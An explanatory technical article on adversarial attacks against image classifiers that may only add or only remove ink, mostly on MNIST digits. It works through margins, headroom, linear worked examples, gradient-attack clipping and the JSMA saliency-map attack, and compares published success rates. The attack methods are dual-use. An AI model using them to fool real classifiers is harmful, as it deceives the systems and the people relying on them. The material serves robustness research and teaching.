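# Adversarial attacks that may only add or only remove image content

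## What does it mean to let an attack only add or only remove?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, which involve images, an attacker slightly changes the pixels of a photograph or scanned digit, and an image classifier gives it a different label even though a person still recognises the original. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies these as evasion attacks, which target a model after it has been trained. It dates the modern method to 2013, when two research groups independently worked out how to compute such changes from a model's gradients.

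Most adversarial attacks on images are two-sided, meaning they may raise some pixel values and lower others. A smaller group may change pixels in one direction only. On a handwritten digit, this means the attacker may draw new strokes but not erase any, or may erase but not draw. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls the options open to an attacker the "action space" and argues that researchers should state those options explicitly and tie them to a realistic threat. A one-way rule limits the action space but need not change the attacker's goal or knowledge of the model.

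### Scores, slopes and sizes

An image with d pixels is a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), each between 0 and 1. A classifier maps this list to one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. For the digits discussed below, d is 784 and there are ten classes.

The gradient of a score lists one slope for each pixel, which is the rate at which the score rises as that pixel is raised and the others are held fixed. If the slope is positive, raising the pixel increases the class's score and lowering it decreases the score. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) gives a toy example of a small network with two inputs, trained to compute logical AND. Its output was 0.11 at the input (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43). Both inputs round to (1, 0), for which the right answer is 0, so raising one number by 0.06 was enough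 to cause an error. The slope is very steep around that point and close to flat wherever either input is near 0, so small changes there have little effect on the output. Because slopes describe the score only near the current input, the attacker has to compute them again after any sizeable change.

How close an image is to being misclassified depends on the gap between the top two scores. The margin is the score of the current class minus the score of its strongest rival:

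m(x) = z_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of z_j(x)

Here y is the current class and z_j(x) is the score of class j. If a picture of a 4 scores 9 for "4", 6 for "9" and less for every other class, its margin is 3, and the label flips once the margin falls below zero. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark covering 102 attack implementations, lists this margin among the quantities that most current attacks try to reduce. An untargeted attack only needs to push the margin below zero, since any wrong label will do. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, so the score of that class has to exceed every other score.

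An attacker's change to an image can be measured in several ways. If δ is the altered image minus the original, its L0 size is the number of pixels that changed, its L2 size is its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and its L∞ size is the largest change to any one pixel. Which of two edits is larger can depend on the measure. Turning 20 blank pixels into full ink is a far smaller edit than shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 when measured by L0 (20 against 784), but a larger one when measured by L2 (about 4.5 against 2.8) or L∞ (1 against 0.1).

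However the change is measured, every pixel must stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image, a requirement called the box constraint. Cinà and colleagues sort attacks that meet it into two families. Some do as much damage as they can within a fixed limit on the size of the change, and their results are reported as success rates. Others look for the smallest change that flips the label, and their results are reported as average or median sizes. Success rates and sizes can't be converted directly into each other, which makes experiments on one-way attacks harder to compare.

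### The MNIST digits

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small grey-scale pictures of digits handwritten by US Census Bureau employees and high-school students, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. According to *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges started from pure black-and-white scans, resized each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, and placed it in a field of 28 by 28 with its centre of mass in the middle. The only grey in the pictures comes from the resizing, which softened the edges of the strokes. The files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 for background to 255 for full ink. Researchers usually divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1, as *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) notes.

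In what follows, "background" means any pixel at exactly 0 and "ink" means any pixel above 0, however faint.

Most of an MNIST picture is background. Since the digit fits in 400 pixels out of 784, at least 384 are blank by construction, and strokes fill well under half of the box itself. Graham (2013), in *Sparse arrays of signatures for online character recognition*, put the average at 150 non-zero pixels, which is 19% of the picture. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) arrives at nearly the same place from the other side, with background at 81.3% on average. The share runs from 75.1% to 90% depending on the digit, and the digit 1 is the emptiest. (The formula printed in that paper is for the share of non-zero pixels, but the figures only make sense as shares of zeros, and Graham's count agrees with that reading.)

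Most pixel values are also close to 0 or 1. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or exactly 1, and that only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Most of that 80% must be background, because there is so little ink. The 6% is about 47 pixels, so roughly a third of the inked pixels in a typical digit are mid-grey, and the rest are either very faint or close to full strength.

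### The two one-sided sets

For an image x, the add-only set contains every image x′ with

x_i ≤ x′_i ≤ 1 for every pixel i

and the remove-only set contains every image x′ with

0 ≤ x′_i ≤ x_i for every pixel i.

An add-only attack must find its adversarial example in the add-only set, and a remove-only attack in the remove-only set. Either set can also be limited to images whose L0, L2 or L∞ distance from x is below some number.

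The add-only and remove-only sets have only x in common. Both lie inside the box that a two-sided attack may search, but most of that box is outside both sets, because an image that gains a stroke in one place and loses one in another belongs to neither. A two-sided attacker can also make any add-only or remove-only change, so the smallest two-sided change that flips a label is at most as large as the smallest one-sided change that does. A one-way rule can therefore never make the attacker's job easier, though how much harder it makes the job has to be measured by experiment. Real attack programs don't always find the smallest change, so if an experiment appears to break this inequality, the likely cause is a poor search.

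The rule is also less artificial on nearly black-and-white images. A pixel at 0 can't go down and a pixel at 1 can't go up, so the box constraint already fixes the direction of change at most pixels. On MNIST, a two-sided attack mostly draws on the background and erases ink, and a one-way rule allows only one of these.

How much an attacker can still change depends on headroom, the distance a pixel's value can move in the allowed direction. The headroom is 1 minus the pixel's value when adding and the value itself when removing. Graham's average digit has 150 ink pixels and 634 background pixels. Even if every ink pixel had a value of 1, a remove-only attacker would have 150 units of headroom in total. The background pixels alone give an add-only attacker 634 units, more than four times as much. Grey ink pixels widen the gap, since a pixel at 0.5 has half a unit less to remove than one at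 1, and half a unit more to add. The same arithmetic gives a ratio of at least 9 to 1 for the digit 1, and at least 3 to 1 for the digit with the most ink.

The add-only set around an image of a 1 includes that 1 with an entire 8 drawn on top of it, while the remove-only set contains only thinner, fainter or broken versions of the 1, down to a blank page.

A tight limit on how much each pixel can change restricts both kinds of attack considerably. Under an L∞ limit of 0.3, an add-only attacker can spread a grey haze over the background but can't draw a solid line, and a remove-only attacker can fade a full stroke to 0.7 but can't erase it. Tramèr and colleagues showed that if the defender rounds every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 before classification, a change of up to 0.3 can survive the rounding at no more than about 6% of the pixels. With this rounding step, an ordinary network without adversarial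 training had an error rate of at most 11.4% under a repeated gradient attack. An L0 limit instead caps the number of pixels changed but doesn't limit how much each one changes. An attacker can draw or erase in the everyday sense only under a limit of this kind, or with no limit.

To a first approximation, the most an attacker can gain from one pixel is the slope of the margin at that pixel multiplied by its headroom, provided the slope has the right sign. A pixel in a blank corner has a full unit of headroom for drawing but may have almost no effect on any score, while a pixel in the stroke that closes the loop of a 9 has at most one unit for erasing and may matter a great deal. The four-to-one ratio compares only headroom, so it doesn't settle whether drawing is the stronger attack.

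### Why "ink" is a better word than "bright"

One-way attacks are often described as brightening or darkening pixels, but these words are ambiguous on MNIST. LeCun and colleagues define 0 as white and 255 as black, like ink on paper. Most image software displays 0 as black, so most people who have come across MNIST know it as white digits on a black background. JuliaHub's *The MNIST database of handwritten digits* describes a data library with a function that flips the images back to black on white. An attack that only brightens pixels can therefore add strokes to the white digits, but it can only erase strokes from the black ones.

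Inverting an image replaces every pixel value x_i with u_i = 1 − x_i. The add-only condition x_i ≤ x′_i ≤ 1 then becomes 0 ≤ u′_i ≤ u_i, which is a remove-only condition. If the classifier undoes the inversion before it computes its scores, every slope also changes sign, and the attack succeeds or fails exactly as before. "Ink" and "background" keep their meaning under inversion because they refer to where the pen went, so adding always means more ink and removing always means less. MNIST stores ink as the bright value, so adding ink raises the pixel values.

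Limiting an attack to adding or removing content requires an agreed empty state, and not everyone accepts that images have one. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that images by their nature involve no "adding" or "removing" of features, and they let their image attacker alter any pixel in either direction. That is reasonable for colour photographs, where a black pixel is as much a part of the scene as a white one. It seems too strong for digits, since an illustration in the same paper shows two attacks on a 1 that look like drawing and erasing. The attack on a standard network turned the 1 into a "0" by adding intensity in a ring around it, while the attack on a network whose weights they had forced to be non-negative had to take intensity away from the 1.

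### A one-way attack is not a one-class attack

Security researchers also use "asymmetric" to mean that only one class is worth attacking, and the two meanings often appear in the same paper. For example, a spammer wants the filter to pass spam as ordinary mail, but nobody tries to get ordinary mail marked as spam. This asymmetry does not by itself restrict how the attacker may change the message.

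Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, study this class asymmetry by itself. They call one class of a two-class classifier "sensitive" and prove a certified radius for each input in that class, which is a size of change below which the label cannot flip. The guarantee covers changes that raise input values, lower them or do both. They contrast their work with earlier defences in malware detection that hold only against attackers who add material without changing existing features.

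Malware has both asymmetries, which is probably why people treat them as one. Its author wants a malicious file to pass as harmless and never the reverse. The author also can't delete or overwrite much without breaking the program, and so usually appends unused bytes. Fleshman and colleagues cite a survey in which nine out of ten works on evading detectors of malicious PDF files assumed an attacker who only adds. Their own rule is stricter than the add-only set defined above, because the attacker may change zeros but not values that are already non-zero. On an image of a digit, the attacker could draw on the background but not darken the grey edges of existing strokes.

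Telling 3s from 8s in MNIST, one of the test problems that Pfrommer and colleagues use, shows how protecting a sensitive class differs from a remove-only rule. If 8 is the sensitive class, the attacker always starts from an 8 and may draw on it, erase from it, or do both. Under a remove-only rule, the attacker may start from either digit but may only erase. Erasing the left side of an 8 to make a 3 satisfies both rules. Adding a stray line to an 8 breaks the remove-only rule, and erasing part of a 3 to get it labelled "8" breaks the sensitive-class rule, because the certificate is not meant to protect 3s.

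## How is a gradient attack kept to one direction?

For a linear classifier, a pixel's slope multiplied by its headroom is exactly what an attacker can gain from that pixel. Such a classifier computes every score as a weighted sum of the pixel values, so its margin over any one rival class is a weighted sum too:

m(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

The weight w_i is the slope of the margin at pixel i, and b is a constant. The weights are the same for every image, so a hand calculation can show how much a one-way rule weakens the attack. Attacks on deep networks mostly repeat this calculation, with the slopes recalculated at each step.

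### The largest fall in a linear margin

Suppose an L∞ limit lets each pixel change by at most ε. A change δ alters the margin by the sum of w_iδ_i. The L∞ limit and the box constraint both apply to each pixel separately, so the attacker can choose the best change for each pixel independently.

A remove-only attacker can lower pixel i by ε or by its whole value x_i, whichever is smaller. Lowering a pixel reduces the margin only if its weight is positive, so the attacker leaves the rest alone. The largest possible fall is

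R(ε) = sum of w_i · min(ε, x_i) over pixels with w_i > 0

An add-only attacker raises the pixels with negative weights, each by at most ε or 1 − x_i:

A(ε) = sum of |w_i| · min(ε, 1 − x_i) over pixels with w_i < 0

No pixel contributes to both sums, so a two-sided attacker can make all of these changes at once, which gives a total fall of A(ε) + R(ε).

As an example, take an image of six pixels, three at full ink and three blank, with b = −0.1.

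| Pixel | Value | Weight | Change that lowers the margin | Headroom for that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | remove | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | remove | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.2 | add | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.9 | add | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.3 | remove | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.4 | add | 1 |

The margin is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.8. The box constraint blocks two changes that would help the attacker, raising pixel 3, which is already at full ink, and lowering pixel 5, which is already blank. The attacker can still remove ink from pixels 1 and 2, which lowers the margin by 1.1ε, and add ink to pixels 4 and 6, which lowers it by 1.3ε. A two-sided attacker can do both and lower it by 2.4ε. The smallest ε that brings the margin to zero is 0.8/2.4 = 0.33 for the two-sided attacker, 0.8/1.3 = 0.62 for the add-only attacker and 0.8/1.1 = 0.73 for the remove-only attacker.

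Adding also requires changing fewer whole pixels than removing. Filling in pixel 4 lowers the margin by 0.9, which is enough. Erasing pixel 1 leaves a margin of 0.2, so the remove-only attacker has to erase pixel 2 as well.

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gives the smallest change that flips a linear classifier when there is no box constraint on the pixel values. Under L∞, this is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.8/2.9 = 0.28. The two blocked pixels account for the entire difference between 0.28 and 0.33.

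How much a one-way rule hinders an attack depends on how the change is measured. The table below also lists the L2 size and the L1 size, which is the sum of the absolute changes.

| Smallest change that removes the margin | Two-sided | Add-only | Remove-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| L2 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| L1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.40 |
| Whole pixels | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Under an L∞ limit, each pixel can change by up to a fixed amount, so a one-way attacker can't use the pixels that should move the other way. Under an L1 limit, or a limit on the number of pixels changed, a two-way attacker puts the whole budget into the usable pixel with the steepest gradient. Here that is pixel 4, and the attacker adds to it, so the add-only rule doesn't weaken the attack.

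On a purely black-and-white image, the better one-way attacker needs at most twice the two-sided L∞ ε, provided that this doubled value doesn't exceed 1. This is because the two one-way rates (1.3 and 1.1 here) add up to the two-sided rate, so the larger is at least half of it.

If it exceeds 1, a one-way attack may be impossible at any size. With b = 0.3 instead of −0.1, the margin in the example would be 1.2. Erasing pixels 1 and 2 completely would still leave a margin of 0.1, so no remove-only attack could succeed. An add-only attack would need an ε just above 0.92.

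Grey pixels complicate the calculation because they run out of headroom early. If pixel 1 had a value of 0.3, the margin would be 0.38. A remove-only attacker would reduce the margin by 1.1 per unit of ε until pixel 1 went blank at ε = 0.3, and by 0.5 per unit after that, so the margin would reach zero at ε = 0.4. An attacker can find this point by sorting the pixels by headroom and tracking the margin as each pixel in turn reaches its limit. Hein and Andriushchenko's algorithms for attacks inside the box run in time proportional to d log d, the time a sort takes.

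### Deep networks: step, then clip

The slopes of a deep network change as the image changes. The simplest gradient attack ignores this. It computes the slopes once, at the original image, and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. This is the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that its designers wanted speed and did not try to find the smallest change. The one-sided versions skip the pixels that would have to move the wrong way:

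- Adding: x′_i = min(1, x_i + ε) if the slope of the margin at pixel i is negative, otherwise x_i.
- Removing: x′_i = max(0, x_i − ε) if the slope is positive, otherwise x_i.

These achieve exactly A(ε) and R(ε) on the six-pixel classifier, but on a deep network they are a first approximation that becomes less accurate as ε grows.

Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, describe each round as a gradient step followed by a projection, which replaces the result with the nearest image that the rules allow. Under an L∞ limit, the box constraint, the limit and the one-way rule each give every pixel a lower and an upper bound. A single clip to the tightest bounds enforces all three:

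- Adding: x_i ≤ x′_i ≤ min(1, x_i + ε)
- Removing: max(0, x_i − ε) ≤ x′_i ≤ x_i

These bounds are relative to the original image x, so they restrict the total change but not the direction of each step. An add-only attack can raise a pixel by 0.2 in one step and lower it by 0.1 in a later step, once other changes have made the extra 0.1 unhelpful. An implementation could instead set every gradient component with the wrong sign to zero before each step. This also keeps the attack in the add-only set, but the attack can then never undo a bad change.

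Under an L2 limit, the projection has to clip changes in the forbidden direction and shrink the total change to fit the limit, and the order matters. Suppose a step in an add-only attack with an L2 limit of 0.5 would raise one pixel by 0.6 and lower another by 0.8, a change of length 1. If the attack shrinks this to length 0.5 and then clips, only a change of 0.3 at one pixel remains. If it clips first, the remaining change is 0.5, which uses the whole limit. Liang and colleagues clip first for the ordinary box.

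A gradient attack can easily stop too soon. In one experiment, two of the attacks in AutoAttack, a standard testing package, ran for longer than usual on 88 small colour photographs and 85 larger ones. The round that gave the best result varied from picture to picture and often came after the package's default stopping point. A one-way attack that fails might therefore have succeeded with more rounds.

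### Building the rule into the variables

An attacker can also avoid clipping by searching over something other than pixel values. A remove-only attack usually uses a multiplicative mask, which gives each pixel a number s_i between 0 and 1, and the altered image is x′_i = s_i x_i. Ink can fade or vanish, but blank pixels stay blank. An add-only attack can instead multiply the empty part of each pixel, 1 − x_i, by s_i, so that x′_i = 1 − s_i(1 − x_i). The attack in *Adversarial Ink* (2023) also uses multiplication, changing each pixel by a percentage of its own value, but it can make ink darker as well as lighter.

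A mask allows the same images as clipping, but the search moves through them differently. The slope of the margin with respect to s_i is the pixel's own slope multiplied by x_i, and a change in s_i changes the pixel by x_i times as much. A plain gradient step therefore moves each pixel in proportion to x_i squared, so a faint pixel at 0.1 moves only a hundredth as far as a full-ink pixel with the same slope. As a result, masks tend to fade strong strokes first and grey edges later.

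The mask values have to stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner compare several ways of enforcing bounds like these. Clipping after each step can disrupt methods that carry information from one step to the next, such as momentum, because they don't account for the change that clipping makes to the image. Clipping inside the function being minimised avoids this problem, but the search can stall. Once a variable is well past its bound, small changes to it have no effect, so its gradient is zero and the search doesn't move it back. Their own solution is a change of variables, in which they write each pixel as ½(tanh(v_i) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any real number v_i, and search over v_i without bounds.

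The same approach works for a mask if s_i is written as a smooth function of an unbounded variable. However, an S-shaped function like tanh is flattest near its ends, and a mask that leaves the image unchanged sits exactly at one end, so a search that begins very close to the original image will move slowly at first.

### Why clipping a finished attack is weaker

Running an ordinary two-sided attack to the end and then undoing every change in the forbidden direction is easier, but it can fail. In the six-pixel example, the smallest two-sided L∞ attack has ε = 0.33. Undoing its deletions leaves additions that lower the margin by only 1.3 × 0.33 = 0.43. The margin is still 0.37, so the attack fails. A larger ε fixes this particular case. On a linear classifier with an L∞ limit, the best change to one pixel doesn't depend on the others, so undoing the deletions in a two-sided attack with ε =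 0.62 gives the best add-only attack with ε = 0.62.

When the pixels share a budget, clipping a two-sided attack does not always give the best one-sided attack. If two whole pixels may change, the best two-sided attack fills pixel 4 and erases pixel 1. Clipping that attack to the remove-only set undoes the change to pixel 4 and leaves a margin of 0.2, so the attack fails. A search confined to the remove-only set from the start would erase pixels 1 and 2 and bring the margin to −0.3.

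Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, studied a closely related mistake in two-sided attacks with an L1 limit. Earlier attacks first projected onto the set of images within the L1 limit and only then clipped to the box. Croce and Hein proved that the result is never farther from the original image than the exact projection is, and that under fairly weak conditions it is strictly closer. The attack then leaves part of the permitted change unused and can't reach some of the permitted images. The exact projection takes essentially the same time to compute, and it improved nearly every attack they compared on two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They did not test one-way rules, but a one-way rule forbids far more changes than the box does, so clipping late could waste more of the permitted change.

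They also worked out the best single step for a linear function inside the box under an L1 limit. The attacker ranks the pixels by the size of their slopes, moves the steepest as far as the box allows, and continues down the list until it reaches the L1 limit. A one-way attacker does the same but skips pixels whose slopes have the wrong sign. In the example, the remove-only attacker erases pixel 1 completely and then 0.4 of pixel 2, which gives the 1.40 in the table.

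Deep networks add another problem, because the effect of one change can depend on another. Suppose a two-sided attack turns a 3 into a 5 by erasing the upper right of the curve and drawing a stroke at the upper left. Keeping only the erasure leaves a 3 with a gap in it. The attack never computed the gradient at that image, so its gradients don't show which further erasure would work best. An attack that clips at every step computes its gradients at images it is allowed to produce.

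### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

The attacks described so far add a restriction to a two-sided method. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2015, is one-way by design. Its user chooses at the outset whether it will raise or lower pixel values. It is a targeted attack that tries to change few pixels, each by a large amount.

The Jacobian in the name is the full table of slopes, with one row for each class and one column for each pixel. From this table the attack takes two numbers per pixel: a_i, the slope of the target class's score, and c_i, the sum of the slopes of all the other classes' scores. An adversarial saliency map combines them into a single score for each pixel:

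- Adding: S(i) = a_i · |c_i|, or 0 if a_i is negative or c_i is positive.
- Removing: S(i) = |a_i| · c_i, or 0 if a_i is positive or c_i is negative.

The adding map identifies pixels where more ink would raise the target class's score and lower the combined score of the other classes. The removing map identifies pixels whose existing ink lowers the target's score and raises the combined score of the others.

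Papernot and colleagues take the slopes from the ten values that the network computes just before converting them into probabilities. They found that the conversion produces extreme slopes, which made the maps less reliable. Using the probabilities would also make half of the test redundant. Because probabilities add up to 1, a pixel that raises the target's probability must lower the total of the others by the same amount, so c_i would always equal −a_i.

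With the earlier values, very few single pixels pass both conditions, so the attack searches over pairs and adds the two pixels' slopes before testing them. In the paper's example, one pixel has a target slope of 5 and a sum of 0.1 for the other classes. It fails the adding test because the other classes would rise slightly. A second pixel, with a target slope of −0.5 and a sum of −6, fails because the target would fall slightly. Together they have a target slope of 4.5 and a sum of −5.9, so the pair passes with a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55. Larger groups would offset such failures even better, but 784 pixels already form 306,936 pairs, and the number of combinations grows quickly with group size.

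The full attack repeats these steps:

1. Compute the slopes at the current image.
2. Among all pairs still in the search, find the one with the highest score on the chosen map.
3. Change both pixels by θ, which is +1 for adding and −1 for removing. This takes them all the way to full ink or to blank.
4. Drop any changed pixel that is now at 0 or 1 from the search.
5. Stop if the network predicts the target class, if the attack has used up its rounds, or if no pixels remain in the search.

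The largest share of the image that the attacker is willing to change determines the number of rounds. In their main experiments, Papernot and colleagues set this share at 14.5%, which allows 56 rounds and changes to 112 pixels. They chose θ = +1 after finding that smaller steps increased the number of pixels changed. With steps this large, each pixel changes only once, so an early mistake is permanent. The slopes are also least reliable for changes this large.

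To check the adding map, they ran the attack on a blank image, once for each target digit. The results for targets 0, 2, 3 and 5 were clearly recognisable as those digits. The removing version can't be tested this way, because a blank image has nothing to remove.

The lack of headroom also affects removal on ordinary digits, because most of their pixels are already blank. The printed algorithm starts with all 784 pixels in the search and drops a pixel only after choosing it, so a program for the removing version can waste rounds on blank pixels unless it excludes them at the start. This could affect the comparison between the paper's success rates of 97.1% for adding and 64.7% for removing.

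### Later variants

*Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) made two changes to the maps. The first, the "weighted" version, multiplies each rival class's slope by that class's probability, so that improbable classes have less influence. If the current class has a probability of 0.5, the target 0.49, one other class 0.01 and the rest zero, the original map counts the slopes of the zero-probability classes as fully as those of the leading class.

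The "Taylor" version keeps those weights and also multiplies each slope by the pixel's headroom (1 − x_i when adding, x_i when removing). Both factors of the score include headroom, so a single pixel halfway to its limit gets a quarter of the score it would get without this multiplication, and a pixel with no headroom gets zero.

Combey and colleagues tested the adding versions on the MNIST test set with the same 14.5% limit. The original attack succeeded 87.3% of the time, the weighted version 97.0% and the Taylor version 98.7%. Successful attacks changed an average of 44.6, 38.1 and 35.5 pixels, respectively. Most of the gain came from the probability weights. This is expected when adding ink, because most MNIST pixels are blank and have the same headroom. Headroom varies much more when removing ink, but Combey and colleagues did not run the Taylor version in that direction.

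Other variants drop the one-way rule and choose a direction at each step, which gives some idea of how much the rule limits an attack. In *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, Wiyatno and Xu (2018) score every pair of pixels for every class and in both directions, then make the highest-scoring change. Both pixels in a pair still move the same way. The attack records each pixel's last direction so that it doesn't alternately raise and lower the same pixel. It is untargeted, and on MNIST it always succeeded, changing 14.9 pixels on average, or 1.9% of the image, a figure that the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) repeats. With steps of 0.1 and a cap of 0.5 on the change to any pixel, it changed 31.5 pixels on average, but the average L2 size of the change fell from 3.04 to 1.71.

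Wiyatno and Xu also compared the free choice of direction with one-way attacks on a second set of networks, which they had trained on the outputs of earlier ones. All of these attacks succeeded every time:

| Average pixels changed | Direction chosen at each step | Adding only | Removing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.1 | 17.9 | 16.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 18.8 | 17.5 | 32.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 19.1 | 15.5 | 19.3 |

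On MNIST, the attack that was free to choose its direction changed about three fewer pixels. On the other two datasets, it changed more pixels than the add-only attack, which would be impossible if both had found the smallest change. All of these attacks are greedy, meaning they take the step that looks best at the time without planning ahead. The comparison also favours the one-way attacks, because their figures come from the easiest of the nine possible target classes for each image. The freer attack had a single run, in which it could target one class at one step and another at the next.

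Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, attacked systems that detect intrusions from records of network traffic. Many features of these records are outside the attacker's control, and others have to agree with one another. For instance, a record of a file transfer over one protocol can't include the flags of another. Because of these limits, their attack checks each feature against both the adding and the removing conditions and moves it in whichever direction passes. They report that this raised the success rate, but they don't give a figure for the effect of this change alone. The same two checks could enforce a different one-way rule for each feature, for example where an attacker can send extra packets but can't take any back.

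Yan, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the transferability of adversarial examples with separable positive and negative disturbances*, keep additions and removals apart throughout the search. Each pixel has an upward allowance of min(1 − x_i, ε) and a downward allowance of min(x_i, ε), the same quantities as in the linear sums A(ε) and R(ε). The altered pixel is

x′_i = x_i + min(1 − x_i, ε) · σ(p_i) − min(x_i, ε) · σ(q_i)

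where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and the search adjusts the unbounded numbers p_i and q_i.

Yan and colleagues wanted to produce images that also fool networks the attacker has no access to. They built attacks against one ImageNet classifier and tried them on another, with an L∞ limit of roughly 15 brightness levels out of 255. The second classifier's accuracy was 49.0% under projected gradient descent, 33.7% under Carlini and Wagner's change of variables and 16.3% under the new method. Yan and colleagues attribute the new method's result partly to its tendency to push pixels to their limits, so the separation of signs may not explain all of the improvement. They always used both terms of the formula, but deleting either one leaves an attack that can only add or only remove, and that never needs clipping.

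## Is erasing as effective as drawing on handwritten digits?

Papernot and colleagues first compared adding and removing ink on ten MNIST digits, one from each class. They tried to turn each digit into each of the other nine, with no limit on how many pixels JSMA could change. Both methods produced the chosen label for all 90 pairs. But when they ran the attack on thousands of images and capped the number of pixels it could change, adding ink produced the chosen label 97.1% of the time and removing ink 64.7%.

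### The 2015 experiment

The network was a version of LeNet, an early design for reading handwritten digits, with two convolutional layers followed by a hidden layer of 500 units. It labelled 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly.

For the adding run, Papernot and colleagues took 10,000 images each from the training, validation and test sets and tried to get every image misclassified as each of the nine wrong labels. The success rate was nearly the same for the three sets (97.05% to 97.19%), so it made little difference whether the network had trained on an image. The removing run was much smaller, with 9,000 attempts, which would correspond to nine targets for each of 1,000 images.

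| | Adding | Removing |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 270,000 | 9,000 |
| Reached the chosen label | 97.1% | 64.7% |
| Average share of pixels changed, successes only | 4.02% (about 32 pixels) | 3.62% (about 28 pixels) |

They chose the 14.5% cap to suit the adding attack, after finding that a higher cap hardly raised its success rate. They describe no similar check for the removing attack and mention no other cap, so they presumably used the same one.

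The gap of 32 percentage points is too large to be due to the smaller sample. Even if all nine attempts on an image succeeded or failed together, the standard error with 1,000 images would be about 1.5 percentage points.

The exact success rates depend on the network. Combey and colleagues measured 87.3% for the original adding attack on a network with 99.49% test accuracy. They also trained a second network, which reached 98.94% accuracy, and the same attack succeeded on 96.7% of the first 1,000 test images, about nine points higher. They did not run the removing attack on either network, so its 64.7% success rate comes from a single network from 2015.

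### Why the lower average does not make erasing cheaper

Removing content failed about twelve times as often as adding it. Successful removals changed slightly fewer pixels on average than successful additions, but these averages leave out the failures.

Suppose an attacker tries to alter three images. Adding content requires changing 10, 30 and 80 pixels, an average of 40. Removing content requires changing 15 and 45 pixels on the first two images and fails on the third. Its average is only 30 because the failed image is not counted, even though removing did worse than adding on all three images.

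The failed attempts, which are excluded, seem to be the ones that would have needed the most pixels. In the adding run, the digit pairs with the lowest success rates also needed the most pixels when the attack succeeded.

A rough correction is to count every failure as a change of 112 pixels, the most the cap allows. This raises the average for removing to about 7.4% of the image, or 58 pixels. The same calculation gives 4.3% for adding, close to the 4.44% that Papernot and colleagues report with failures included. The 7.4% assumes that failed removals used all their rounds, but it is consistent with their remark elsewhere in the paper that negative values of θ increased the number of pixels changed.

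A cleaner comparison needs runs in which erasing and drawing both nearly always succeed, so that few images drop out. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports such runs, all with success rates of 99.9% or 100%. For the targeted attacks, it counts only the target class that took the fewest rounds for each image. The untargeted attacks use a modified saliency map to lower the score of the correct class.

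| Average pixels changed | Adding, easiest target | Removing, easiest target | Adding, untargeted | Removing, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34.8 | 32.1 | 17.6 | 19.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.1 | 82.2 | 18.8 | 33.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 17.5 | 19.6 |

On MNIST, removing takes about three pixels fewer than adding with the easiest target, and about two more with no target.

A gap of two or three pixels between adding and erasing could easily come from the searches, which miss the smallest possible edits by much more than that. An edit that reaches the easiest target also counts as a successful untargeted edit, so the smallest possible edit is the same size for both goals. But the targeted adding attack changed 17 more pixels on average than the untargeted one, only because its search was worse.

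The table does show that erasing works on MNIST when the attacker can choose the easiest wrong label. The large gap reported in 2015 comes from attacks that tried for every label, including the hard ones, under a cap.

### Lost information or too little ink?

Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels lowers the image's "information entropy", making it harder for the network to extract the information needed to classify the image. They offer this as an intuition and do not measure entropy.

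Removing ink from the average digit lowers its Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable a pixel is, at least by a crude measure that treats every pixel as either ink or background and ignores position. The average digit has 150 ink pixels out of 784, which gives about 0.70 bits per pixel. Removing 28 ink pixels lowers that to 0.62, while adding 32 raises it to 0.78.

It is less clear why lower entropy should protect the classifier. If an image holds less information, the correct label should also be harder to extract, which would help an attacker who accepts any wrong label. The explanation makes more sense for a targeted attack, which must make the network output one particular class. Erasing could weaken the evidence for the current digit without adding any for the target digit. But blank space can also raise a class's score, as when erasing part of the left side of an 8 makes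 it look more like a 3.

This kind of entropy also depends only on how many pixels the attacker erases. Two edits that each remove 28 pixels lower it equally, even if one cuts through the stroke that distinguishes a 9 from a 4 and the other only roughens an edge.

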